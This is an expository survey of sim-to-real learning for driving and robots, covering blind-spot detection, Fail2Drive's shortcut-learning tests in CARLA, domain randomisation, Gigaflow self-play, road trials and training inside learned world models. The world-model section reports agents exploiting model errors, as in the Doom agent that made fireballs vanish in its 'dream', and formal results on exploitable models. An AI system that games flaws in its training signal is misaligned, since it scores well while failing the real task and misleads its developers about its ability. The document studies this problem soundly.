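The original method relies on an oracle that makes no serious mistakes. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. In one experiment, an agent learns to drive on a simulated highway with cars and trucks but no ambulances. Its "human" partner, again a program, can deal with ambulances but not with trucks. This time the agent can detect ambulances, but it has learned to ignore them because they never mattered in training.

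The system fits a simple model to the person's demonstrations and looks for features that affect the person's choices but not the agent's. When the two would act differently, it labels the situation a blind spot of the agent if such a feature is present, and otherwise attributes the difference to human error. To find the person's blind spots, it predicts what the person would do in the simulator, where the agent's policy is reliable, and looks for choices much worse than the agent's. Two classifiers then estimate the probabilities that a new situation is a blind spot for the agent ($p_a$) and for the person ($p_h$). The agent acts if $p_a \le p_h$, and otherwise the person does.

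On the highway and in a version of Catcher, this rule earned nearly as much reward as a hand-off rule trained directly in the "real" environment, and much more than the agent or the person alone. The search for relevant features was essential because the highway had green trees in the simulator and red trees in the "real" version. Without the search, the system treated red trees as a sign of trouble and gave the person permanent control.

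The rule always chooses one of the two, even when neither can handle the situation, as might happen with an ambulance among trucks. Ramakrishnan and colleagues leave such joint blind spots out of their model.

### What the agent has to be able to see

All these methods assume that blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe. The researchers suggest size and colour for ambulances. But such a correlation only narrows the search. In our example, the agent would have to ask about 200 large white vehicles for every ambulance, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for a question is less than 0.5, the average penalty for driving on. If ambulances came in every size and colour, the agent would have to ask about all vehicles or none.

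A more specific clue helps in proportion to the share of ambulances it identifies. Ramakrishnan and colleagues mention a noisy feature that can predict 30% of them. If we assume that this feature never flags ordinary cars, the agent would ask about only one large white vehicle in 667. The average penalty for its mistakes would fall from 0.5 to 0.35, but it would still drive past the other 70% of ambulances.

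The definition is also very broad. A single unacceptable case makes an observation a blind spot, and on real roads almost any ordinary view could hide one, such as black ice on a lane that looks clear. A useful warning has to account for how likely and how harmful the error is. In 2020, Ramakrishnan and colleagues left the trade-off between making mistakes and asking questions to future work.

Games are also much simpler than roads. A situation in the original Catcher consists of three numbers, so the same situations recur constantly and each collects many labels. Camera images almost never repeat, so developers would first have to group similar ones, and a poor grouping could again put ambulances in the same group as cars. The simulated oracle also reacts instantly, whereas a person's correction comes late and the agent may connect it with the wrong action. The researchers acknowledged both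 difficulties and had not yet tested the method with human users.

### Tests with people and physical robots

A year later, some of the group worked with real people, but with the roles reversed, so that a program looked for the people's blind spots. In *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021), participants were asked to memorise three recipes and prepare 25 dishes in a mock kitchen where salt and sugar looked the same. About 24% of all actions were wrong, but mistakes with salt and sugar accounted for only 7 percentage points of this. The program had to separate these systematic errors from forgetfulness and carelessness. It identified exactly the right pair of ingredients in about 30% of cases, compared with 0.2% by chance. However, it was given the correct action for every situation, an advantage no driving system has.

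Later comparisons suggest that deciding when to ask is difficult in general. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 methods in 19 simulated environments. Each agent first mastered its training tasks alone. On unfamiliar tasks, it then had to decide when to hand control to a simulated expert and when to take it back. No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, at a rate chosen in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

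Work on physical robots has made more progress, though on easier kinds of error. *ReDex* (2026) describes how human corrections on a real robot hand can adapt skills learned in simulation to new objects. It uses the corrections to train new policies, not to predict errors.

*When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, 2026) does predict errors, for a humanoid robot that stacks trays and cups and inserts a marker into a groove. People corrected the robot during 8–10 attempts per task, and a classifier learned from these attempts to recognise when a correction would soon be needed. As in Catcher, the choice of training examples was crucial. A classifier trained on moments during a correction never responded in ten runs without a person, because in its training examples the person's intervention had already changed what the robot observed. One trained on the moments just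 before a correction responded in all ten. On the marker task, though, it anticipated only 17 of 36 corrections in data it had not trained on.

When this classifier responds, the robot applies a small learned adjustment instead of asking for help. The complete system raised the average success rate from 33% to 75%. The robot's original policy was learned from human demonstrations, so simulated feedback did not cause these errors.

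Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) ran the closest physical test of asking for help in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*. They trained a policy in simulation to predict whether a robot could continue alone and whether human help would improve matters. Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot and checked the objects it had detected as it explored an outdoor area. They compared the policy with a fixed rule that raised an alert whenever the robot barely moved or stopped covering new ground.

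With the learned policy, the robot explored 678 square metres on average, compared with 596 under the fixed rule and 569 without alerts. It issued 10.7 alerts per session instead of 17, and 63% of them led to useful help, compared with 47% under the fixed rule. Participants also reported a lower workload. So a warning system trained in simulation can work on a real machine. But Spot's difficulties show up in data it already has, such as its speed and the area it has covered. A car that has just failed to pull over for an ambulance is still moving at normal speed along a clear road, so similar data would not reveal its mistake.

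## Driving models trained in simulators and tested on new situations

The blind-spot experiments mostly used simple games. Driving models are harder to judge because they can score well on a test either by learning a general rule, such as keeping clear of obstacles, or by memorising the particular obstacles in their simulator. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tried to distinguish between the two by testing models on pairs of routes that differ in one element.

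### One change per route

They worked in CARLA, the simulator Sisask and colleagues used to test their Tartu policies. CARLA is the standard test bed for research on learned driving, but it comes with a limited set of objects and traffic situations, and the usual tests reuse situations from training.

The team built 100 pairs of routes, averaging 219 metres, on a large map with suburbs, industrial districts and country roads. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic. One contains only what standard CARLA offers, and the other adds or changes one thing. These changes fall into 17 types. For example, a pig might cross the road instead of a pedestrian, or a construction site might lack its warning sign.

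The success rate $S$ is the share of runs in which the car reaches its destination without an infraction. The driving score $D$ gives partial credit for runs with infractions. The team combines them in a harmonic mean:

$$H = \frac{2DS}{D+S}$$

A model called SimLingo, for example, had $D = 82.6$ and $S = 79.3$ on the familiar routes, giving $H = 80.9$. On the altered routes it had $D = 71.7$ and $S = 55.0$, giving $H = 62.2$, a fall of 23%. $H$ is zero if no run succeeds, however far the car got.

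### Seven models that learned by imitation

| Model | What it receives | Success, familiar routes | Success, altered routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% |

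The success rate fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms. In absolute terms, the mean dropped from 63% to 48%.

All seven models learned by imitating programs that drove, not from reward. A comparison in *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the demonstrator for five of them. UniAD, Orion and HiP-AD copied Think2Drive, which had itself learned from reward in a simulator, while SimLingo and TransFuser++ copied PDM-Lite, a set of hand-written rules. TCP trained on the same recordings as UniAD, and PlanT 2.0 also learned from demonstrations in CARLA. The feedback was therefore simulated in every case, but it only showed the model what the expert did in each situation. A model trained this way is never penalized during training for driving into an obstacle.

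Gerstenecker and colleagues mention two reward-trained systems, Gigaflow and CaRL, among those whose developers make strong claims about robustness. They tested neither, so their results don't show how a model trained directly on reward would perform in new situations.

The team looked more closely at only the four models that drove reliably on the familiar routes, because percentage changes mean little for the others. UniAD's combined score for steering round unfamiliar obstacles, for example, rose by 84%, but only to 13. The next table shows how the four models' combined scores changed for each type of manoeuvre the altered routes required.

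| Model | Ignore something irrelevant | Slow or stop for an unfamiliar cause | Steer round an unfamiliar obstacle | Behave in a new way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | +4.1% | −5.6% | −27.1% | −46.6% |
| SimLingo | −5.9% | −9.0% | −32.2% | −64.2% |
| TransFuser++ | −2.2% | −7.8% | −30.6% | −43.9% |
| PlanT 2.0 | −13.7% | −6.2% | −44.4% | −59.7% |
| Average | −4.4% | −7.2% | −33.6% | −53.6% |

In the two middle columns, the familiar route usually contains the standard version of the same problem, so the drop in score measures the effect of unfamiliarity. For most of the new behaviours in the last column, the familiar route has no obstacle at all. If a model scores 100 on an empty road and 40 on a blocked one, the drop reflects the added difficulty as well as the unfamiliarity.

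### Shortcut learning

Shortcut learning means relying on a cue that predicts the right answer in training but is not what makes it right. For example, the standard construction site in the CARLA simulator always has a warning sign and cones, and it always blocks the lane. If a model learns from 1,000 such sites, the rules "change lanes if there is a warning sign" and "change lanes if the lane is blocked" give the same answer at every site, so nothing in the training favours the correct one. Even if ten of the sites had no sign, the rule about the sign would still be right 99% of the time.

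Gerstenecker and colleagues removed parts of the site to find out which cue each model had learned. Without the main warning sign, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0, while SimLingo's fell only from 76 to 56. PlanT 2.0 depended on the cones, scoring 100 at complete sites and 0 when the team removed the cones but left the large sign. Since PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object, its failure can't be a perception error. It had learned to react to cones rather than to whatever was in its lane.

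The models did even worse with obstacles that CARLA never uses as obstacles. TransFuser++ had a combined score of 23, and the other three scored between 11 and 12. Many of these objects came from the same source as CARLA's own, so an unfamiliar drawing style is an unlikely explanation. In one example, the obstacle is plainly visible in the lidar data of TransFuser++, but the model detects no object and hits it. The lidar had measured the distance correctly, but the software that interprets the measurements had learned to detect only the shapes in its training data, so the extra sensor did not prevent this error.

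In another test, trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the entire road, and the car had to wait 60 seconds until they disappeared. TransFuser++ sometimes detected the blocking vehicle correctly but still planned to continue at full speed. Obstacles in its training data had always left a way past, so it had no examples of stopping and waiting for one to clear. PlanT 2.0, which received exact positions as input, had the largest fall on these routes, at 69.5%.

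One test blocked the road with a large wall, which in four out of five cases displayed a full-size picture of a road. All four models' scores fell from about 100 to 0, meaning that no run succeeded. SimLingo sometimes followed the road in the picture and even correctly identified a car in it. But the models' inability to stop for a blocked road would probably have caused most of these crashes even without a picture. The models also failed when the wall was plain brick, and PlanT 2.0 receives no images that could deceive it.

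A group of pedestrians walking along the lane caused similar trouble. SimLingo, which can describe its decisions in words, collided in 87% of these runs, and its descriptions often mentioned a car or cyclist that wasn't there. It had learned to follow vehicles in training, and apparently described the pedestrians as the most similar thing it knew how to follow. Such descriptions aren't a reliable safeguard even on familiar routes. Ling and colleagues found that generating them improved SimLingo's driving on 14.5% of those routes and made it worse on 23.6%.

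Animals were easier for the models. The only walking figures in standard CARLA are people, and the team added 17 animals. A person would brake for a pig as well as a deer. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to react correctly to deer and zebras, whose long legs look somewhat human, than to pigs and crocodiles, which they often ignored or misclassified. HiP-AD tended to detect only the long legs and label them a pedestrian. This is the same error as with the plastic bag, but here it leads to the right action, because a car should brake for a deer too.

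In standard CARLA, only emergency vehicles cross a junction when the model's car has priority. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided more often when an ordinary car did so. They had apparently learned to expect this only from emergency vehicles, even though the other car's movement should have been enough warning.

The models' internal errors did not always lead to crashes. When parked cars stood at odd angles, TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often predicted the usual angle but could still steer past the cars. Some penalties were also for errors that were not dangerous. SimLingo still recognised stop signs partly covered by snow or stickers, but its stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% because it stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalises.

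Simulation contributes to these shortcuts by making them perfectly reliable. Real construction sites vary, so recordings of them would sometimes lack the sign, which would weaken the shortcut without removing it. Networks trained on real photographs also come to depend on details that people don't use, as the comparisons with blurred pictures showed. The shortcuts in CARLA should be easier to fix because its users can add varied sites, and Gerstenecker and colleagues released tools for doing so.

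### More misses than false alarms

These results do not fit the plastic bag story very well. The models did best where the right response was to ignore something, such as a crowd on the pavement, a construction site in another lane or a picture of a child on a bus stop. Their typical error was failing to react to a real obstacle. PlanT 2.0 was the main exception. It swerved widely around a mailbox on the centre line, although it could have passed without leaving its lane. It probably did so because the mailbox stood where a traffic cone would stand at a construction site.

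The scores favour this conclusion to some extent, because a miss usually ends in a collision, which fails the run, while a car that slows down needlessly can still complete its route. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 drove about 10% slower when irrelevant objects were present, yet kept combined scores above 80. Such hesitation might matter more on a real road with traffic behind. Also, none of the 17 types of change puts a harmless object directly in the car's path, so the mailbox and similar objects test whether a car will drive past them, but not whether it will drive through something like the bag.

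Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to CARLA, whose graphics are only partly realistic. They argue that robustness there is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. The claim that it is necessary is open to question, since a model that learned from real camera images could fail in CARLA because of the graphics and still drive well on real roads.

The combined score of a rule-based expert with access to the simulator's true state fell only slightly, from 96.3 to 94.6. This shows that nearly all of the new situations are solvable. It isn't evidence that hand-written rules generalise better than learned ones, because the team had extended the expert to cover those situations.

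### Varying the simulator on purpose

If a simulator with too little variety produces shortcuts, an obvious response is to vary it deliberately. Domain randomisation does this so widely that, ideally, reality looks to the agent like one more variant. Let $\xi$ stand for a full set of simulator settings, such as colours, lighting, friction and sensor noise. Ordinary training maximises the expected reward $J_\xi(\pi)$ for one fixed $\xi$. Domain randomisation draws new settings from a range $P$ for each practice run and looks for the policy that does best on average:

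$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right]$$

A cue that works only under some settings loses its value, so training favours cues that work under all of them.

Early results were encouraging. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a detector on crude simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects on a table to within about 1.5 centimetres. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube in simulations that varied the friction, gravity and cube size. The real hand could then solve the cube, though only in about a fifth of attempts when the cube was fully scrambled.

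The method has a price, which the Tartu simulator illustrates. Sisask and colleagues gave each car a random grip coefficient $\mu$ between 0.7 and 1.3 and did not reveal it to the policy. The highest speed at which a car can take a bend of radius $r$ is

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu g r},$$

where $g$ is 9.81 m/s². In a bend with a radius of 20 metres, this is 42 km/h for the car with the least grip and 57 km/h for the one with the most. A policy that can't tell which car it is driving has to stay near 42 to be safe, so it is slower than necessary in most cars. In return, it also copes with a real car whose grip nobody has measured exactly.

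Domain randomisation covers only what the builders decide to vary. If they gave the cones at CARLA's construction sites a thousand colours but always put a warning sign beside them, a driving model could still learn to recognise every simulated site by the sign alone.

### 1.6 billion kilometres of self-play

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that simulation alone can produce good driving. The team, at Apple, trained a policy without any human driving data, using self-play, the method by which Go programs learn from games against themselves. Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs tens of thousands of small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One neural network controls every road user, including the trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Each has its own destination and weights for the parts of the reward, so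 some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic.

The policy learns how its own road user should behave but not how the others will, so it has to prepare for drivers of every kind. The team also added random noise to the vehicles' movements and stretched, sheared and mirrored the maps, a form of domain randomisation.

Such a policy soon learns very little from ordinary driving, because the outcome nearly always matches its prediction. The training algorithm therefore discards up to 80% of the experience and keeps the moments when an action was clearly better or worse than predicted. A full run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. At the team's estimate of under $5 per million kilometres, the run costs less than $8,000.

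The team then tested the policy, without further training, on three benchmarks with different maps, traffic and scoring rules. It outperformed the best earlier systems on each, although developers had trained or designed those systems for that benchmark. On nuPlan, which uses recordings of real traffic, it scored 93.8 out of 100 in the version where other cars react, compared with 92.1 for the best-known hand-designed planner.

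Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also examined the collisions. The policy had 15 in 1,118 scenarios on nuPlan, and they judged that it could not be blamed for any. In nine of them, faulty data had placed another road user inside the car. On Waymax, which is also built from real recordings, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The team considered five of these avoidable and the policy's fault. They were judging their own system, but they published videos of all the reported incidents.

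In the Gigaflow simulator, the trained policy drove about 3 million kilometres between incidents, while people in the United States drive about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police. The policy's result is less impressive than it first appears because people share the road with strangers, while the policy drove among copies of itself. The copies were all set to put safety first, and there was less noise than in training.

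The CARLA maps were also not completely new to the Gigaflow policy, because its eight training maps are altered versions of them. *TerraZero* criticises this reliance on variants of a few synthetic maps, and the Tartu results suggest that it may matter. The Tartu policies were trained with the same general recipe but on a different map, and they scored between 17 and 30 on three sets of CARLA routes where the Gigaflow policy scored between 92 and 99. The map can't explain the whole gap, because the Tartu networks were also about a tenth of the size and had far less practice, and their simulator handled stop signs differently. The nuPlan and Waymax results are stronger evidence of generalisation, since those maps come from real cities.

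That much experience may not be necessary. *CaRL* (2025) reports 93.1 on the same nuPlan test for a reward-trained planner that used a thousandth of the experience. Training took a similar amount of computation because the simulator was slower.

### A policy that cannot misread a bag

The Gigaflow policy receives no images, only a list of nearby road users with their positions, sizes, directions and speeds, plus points along the lanes, road edges and stop lines. It can't mistake a bag for a pedestrian, because the objects on the road have already been identified. On nuPlan and Waymax, labelling software had identified them from real sensor data, with some mistakes, such as missing traffic-light states and obstacles that appeared at the last moment. The policy tolerated these mistakes well. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that they worked only in simulation and largely left out perception,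 and that nobody should draw conclusions about physical roads before someone has tested the transfer.

A policy of this kind also can't recognise a bag. Suppose the perception system detects an object 40 centimetres wide, one metre ahead of the kerb and moving sideways at walking pace. That description fits a bag and a small child equally well. This is a blind spot as defined in the previous section, because two situations that require different actions produce the same observation. Gigaflow treats every fixed obstacle as a stationary vehicle, so the policy will presumably avoid the bag like any other obstacle.

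That design protects against some of the failures in Fail2Drive. If hay bales, vans and walls are all boxes of different sizes, the policy can't learn that only objects with a certain appearance block the road. In one of the team's tests, the policy chose another route when an obstruction appeared 156 metres ahead. But the same simplification makes a false alarm for the bag almost inevitable unless the perception software removes the bag from the list. Sisask and colleagues also leave out the type of object, because their real car's perception software doesn't distinguish pedestrians from vehicles. They expect the policy to infer the type from size and speed if necessary, which can distinguish a bus from a bicycle but not the bag from the child.

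Several groups have since tried to connect self-play to camera images. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, a teacher model first learns by self-play from object lists. A student model then drives in a simulator that draws cars and people as plain boxes, and learns to copy what the teacher would do at each moment. Because the student is driving, it also gets corrections for situations caused by its own mistakes, which models that imitate recorded drives rarely get. Finally, the researchers retrain the perception part, but not the planning part, on real images paired with simulated ones.

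The student scored 38.5 on HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator reconstructed from real recordings, compared with 38.1 for the best model trained on human driving. *Pictura* (2026) describes training by self-play directly from camera-like views and testing on road layouts from real recordings, which the simulator redraws in its own style. Neither set of tests included a physical car.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) write in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that pure self-play in simulation can lead to "effective but alien driving conventions" that are incompatible with people. They address this by adding a small amount of human driving data.

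### On physical vehicles

Small robots offer the simplest evidence that a policy trained on simulated images can drive with a real camera. In *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* (2026), a small vehicle trained only in simulation avoided a cardboard obstacle in a laboratory corridor in every real trial. It began to turn earlier or later depending on where the obstacle stood, so it had not simply memorised one manoeuvre. Its top speed was 0.3 metres per second, and its path varied more than in simulation. *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) reports similar success with a Duckiebot, a miniature robot car, on two physical tracks with and without obstacles. The robot's policy was guided in training by a teacher policy trained with domain randomisation, and it did better than the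 teacher both in simulation and on the real tracks.

In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy by reward in the CARLA simulator and ran it on a full-size electric Ford van in Madison, Wisconsin, without using any real driving data to train it. The policy needs a top-down map of its surroundings, which CARLA supplies perfectly. To make this map on the van, an existing network trained on real street photographs labelled each camera image, and a geometric calculation projected the labels onto the ground. Another component translated the policy's chosen speed and curve into commands for the van. Setting up and calibrating the vehicle took about half an hour.

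Two policies, trained with different rewards, each drove a van with the same equipment in 20 trials per task. The better policy succeeded 18 times at following another vehicle, 16 times at getting round an obstacle and 15 times at handling a stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian nearby. The weaker one succeeded 14, 5 and 2 times. At the stop sign, the safety driver had to intervene in 4 of the better policy's trials and 16 of the weaker one's. For both policies, a model that relates images to text supplied part of the reward during training. For the weaker policy, it compared single images with fixed descriptions of good and bad driving. For the better one, a larger model also examined sequences of images whenever a possible hazard appeared and lowered the reward if the car kept going. Both policies used the same camera software, so the difference in results probably comes from what the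 simulated feedback penalised.

The test conditions were easy, though. A safety system limited the van to 15 km/h and could brake for nearby obstacles, and all the trials took place on one day. The better policy succeeded in at most 10% of runs in simulated towns it had not trained in. Huang and colleagues conclude that they have bridged the gap in sensors and vehicle behaviour but not the gap between familiar and unfamiliar places. The Gigaflow policy, by contrast, coped with new cities but never had to work with a real camera or car.

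In *DriveZero* (September 2026), the carmaker Xiaomi reports the most ambitious road test so far, in which a small fleet drove with a simulation-trained policy in real traffic, including on a crowded city street. The policy, DriveRL, learned by reward and self-play in simulated scenes built from the company's driving records. The records supplied starting positions and destinations, but the policy did not imitate the human drivers. A separate version, trained on nuPlan's recordings without self-play, scored 94.3 on the reactive nuPlan test, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8. The road test is also the least documented so far, because Xiaomi gives no distances, interventions or false alarms for the real cars. The report therefore shows that such a policy can drive in traffic, but not how often it makes mistakes.

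Like the Gigaflow policy, DriveRL receives a list of objects. On the road, the car's detection software supplies this list, and Xiaomi's description does not cover how that software treats litter. Xiaomi also built a version that drives from camera images alone, but it describes road tests only for DriveRL.

Xiaomi addressed one weakness of the Tartu simulator, in which the policy always receives the true position of every object. During training, it mixed in the flawed output of real detection software and varied the simulator widely. A policy trained this way can encounter falsely detected pedestrians before it drives on a road. If the reward depends on what was really there, braking for a false detection slows the car's progress, and the policy can learn to give less weight to objects that flicker or move implausibly. It would still have trouble with a bag that the software steadily detects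 as a person.

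## Robots trained inside learned world models

CARLA, Gigaflow and the Tartu simulator run on rules that programmers wrote. Such rules are hard to write accurately for a robot arm that has to fold a towel or push a cube into a dustpan. A world model avoids this problem by learning from recordings. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a program that generates plausible video as a world model only if it predicts how the robot's actions change what happens next.

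Training inside such a model, or "in imagination", repeats four steps. The policy picks an action, the world model predicts what the camera would record next, a reward model scores the prediction, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy. The robot doesn't move. Training in a hand-built simulator follows the same loop, but here neural networks replace the physics and usually the scoring rules. If either network is wrong, the policy can learn the wrong behavior from its error.

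### An agent that cheated in its dream

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) is the best-known early demonstration of the idea, although Schmidhuber had worked on the idea since 1990. It used a level of the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

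Their system had three parts. One network compressed each picture into 64 numbers. A second network, the predictive part of the world model, used those numbers and the agent's move to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. It had learned from 10,000 games played with random moves. The third part, a controller with only 1,088 adjustable numbers, chose the moves. An evolutionary algorithm tried out many variants of the controller in the world model's simulation of the game, which Ha and Schmidhuber called the "dream", and favoured those that survived longest.

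In early experiments, the agent learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing in some games. When a fireball began to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in a particular way. Neither trick works in the real game. The world model only approximated the game, and the agent had found situations, unlike those in the recordings, where the approximation was inaccurate. The controller also received the world model's internal memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the inner workings of the game engine. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes the agent as optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

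Their remedy was to make the dream less predictable. The world model produces a range of possible next states and draws one at random, and a setting called temperature controls how widely the draws vary. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent at each of five temperatures and then tested it in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
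| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random moves | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents were almost perfect in the dream and slightly worse than random in the game. At 0.10, the world model had so little randomness that it never sampled the outcomes in which a fireball appears, so the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. At 1.15, the dream was harder than the game, and the agent did better in the game than in training. The extra randomness works much like domain randomisation, because a trick that relies on one exact prediction fails when the predictions vary. Too much randomness makes the dream too hard to learn from, which may be why the score fell again at 1.30. Scores also varied a lot between individual games, with a standard deviation of 556 around the best average.

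The agent with the highest dream score was the worst of the five in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best temperature only by playing the real game, which is easy with Doom but not with a robot.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

A world model can be right on average and still mislead. Suppose we have 1,000 policies that all truly succeed 50% of the time, and a world model whose estimates of their success rates are off by 10 percentage points (one standard deviation), as often too high as too low. We pick the policy with the highest estimate. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to succeed about

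$$50\% + 3.24 \times 10\% \approx 82\%$$

of the time. Its real success rate is still 50%. With only 10 policies to choose from, the winner would appear to succeed 65% of the time, and with 100, 75%. The harder we search, the more the estimate exaggerates.

Selection helps if some policies are actually better than others. If true success rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the selected policy will appear to succeed about 86% of the time but will actually succeed about 57% of the time. So a robot can improve through training in a learned world model while its developers greatly overestimate the improvement.

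Real training differs from this example because it changes one policy gradually. Similar policies share most of the world model's errors, so 1,000 of them amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent draws. But because the errors are shared, the training algorithm can exploit them a little more with each update. If moving slightly left makes a fireball slightly less likely in the dream, the next update will move the agent further left, and the agent may soon reach situations that the recordings never covered.

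### How far off a world model can be

The simulation lemma limits the difference between a policy's value in the model and its value in reality. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved the original version in 2002, and Sam Lobel and Ronald Parr found the tightest possible version in 2024. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and each later step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. The effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter, is $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's one-step predictions, measured as total variation distance. If $\delta$ is 0.01, the model misjudges the probability of any next event by at most one percentage point, whatever the situation and action. Then for every policy $\pi$,

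$$\left|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{model}}(\pi)\right| \;\le\; h - \frac{h}{1 + (h-1)\,\delta}.$$

A simple example reaches this limit. A robot earns a reward of 1 per step for as long as it holds a cup. In the model the cup never slips, so holding it is worth $h$. In reality it slips with probability $\delta$ at each step, and the robot earns nothing afterwards. The real value $V$ satisfies $V = 1 + \gamma(1-\delta)V$, which gives $V = h/(1+(h-1)\delta)$. The difference $h - V$ equals the right-hand side of the lemma.

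With $\delta = 0.01$ and a horizon of 10 steps, the model's estimate can be off by at most 0.83 out of 10. With a horizon of 100 steps, it can be off by 49.7 out of 100. The same model may therefore be good enough for a short task and useless for a long one. The lemma also implies that choosing the policy that looks best in the model loses at most twice the bound, because the model may overestimate that policy and underestimate the truly best one.

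### Why almost every imperfect model can mislead

The lemma concerns the size of the error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper by researchers at the universities of Edinburgh and Stanford, concerns whether the model puts policies in the right order. A model is exploitable, by its definition, if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) > J_{\text{real}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{model}}(\pi') > J_{\text{model}}(\pi).$$

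A developer who relied on the model would replace $\pi$ with $\pi'$ and end up with a worse robot.

The main theorem applies to any policy set that contains an "open subset", meaning a policy and all the policies whose action probabilities differ only slightly from it. On such a set, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as they rank in reality, or all the policies have the same value in either the model or reality.

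The proof compares how a policy's value in the model and its value in reality change as the policy changes. If the directions of increase differ at some point, a small step can raise the value in the model while lowering it in reality, so the model ranks the policies before and after that step in the wrong order. If the directions agree throughout even a small region, the mathematical form of the value function forces them to agree everywhere, and the two rankings are identical. This rules out a crude model that developers might have hoped for, one that fails to distinguish some policies but never reverses their order.

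The theorem still applies when the choice is restricted to nearly optimal policies, or to policies that almost always choose the same action in the same situation. But the first restriction limits the harm. If every policy is within 0.1 of the best possible real value, a wrong ranking can reduce the real value of the chosen policy by at most 0.1.

The paper therefore also defines a weaker condition. A model is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if the two rankings contradict each other by more than $\varepsilon$ on both sides. The paper rules this out for every effective horizon up to a certain limit, which it calls safe:

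$$h_{\text{safe}} = m + \sqrt{m^2 + \varepsilon\,\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}, \qquad \text{where } m = \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the safe horizon is 11 steps. To extend it to 101 steps, we would have to reduce the model's error by a factor of 100, to $\delta = 0.0001$.

The main theorem proves that a misranked pair exists, but not that training will find it or that the mistake will cause a large loss. In the paper's toy examples, which have a horizon of 10, the model's error and the resulting loss are only loosely related. A very inaccurate model ($\delta = 0.81$) misranked policies by at most 0.66, while a somewhat more accurate one ($\delta = 0.64$) misranked them by up to 4.35. The guaranteed limits were 8.79 and 8.52, respectively.

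The proofs also assume finitely many situations and actions, and an agent that knows exactly which situation it is in. A robot with a camera meets neither condition. Its policy is also a neural network with far fewer parameters than there are possible pictures, so the policies it can represent don't form an open subset. For video, $\delta$ is probably close to 1 even in a useful model, because generated pictures that are slightly blurrier than real ones count as almost entirely different. The safe horizon would then be barely longer than a single step. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether exploitation is a serious problem for robots.

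### Dreamer 4 and the Minecraft diamond

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent could not practise in the game and had only 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, much as a robot might have only recordings of people operating it.

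Training had three phases. The world model first learned to predict the recorded video from the players' actions. The team then added a policy that imitated the players and a reward model that recognised completed tasks, such as making a pickaxe. In the last phase, the policy practised in short episodes imagined by the world model, each starting from a moment in the recordings. Another component estimated the reward that would follow each episode, so the world model didn't have to generate the whole game.

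Two design choices guard against exploitation of the world model's errors. The training objective penalizes the agent for straying from the policy that imitated the players, which keeps it near situations covered by the world model's training data. The team also gave the policy, but not the world model, extra training on successful clips, because a world model trained mostly on successes will predict success too often.

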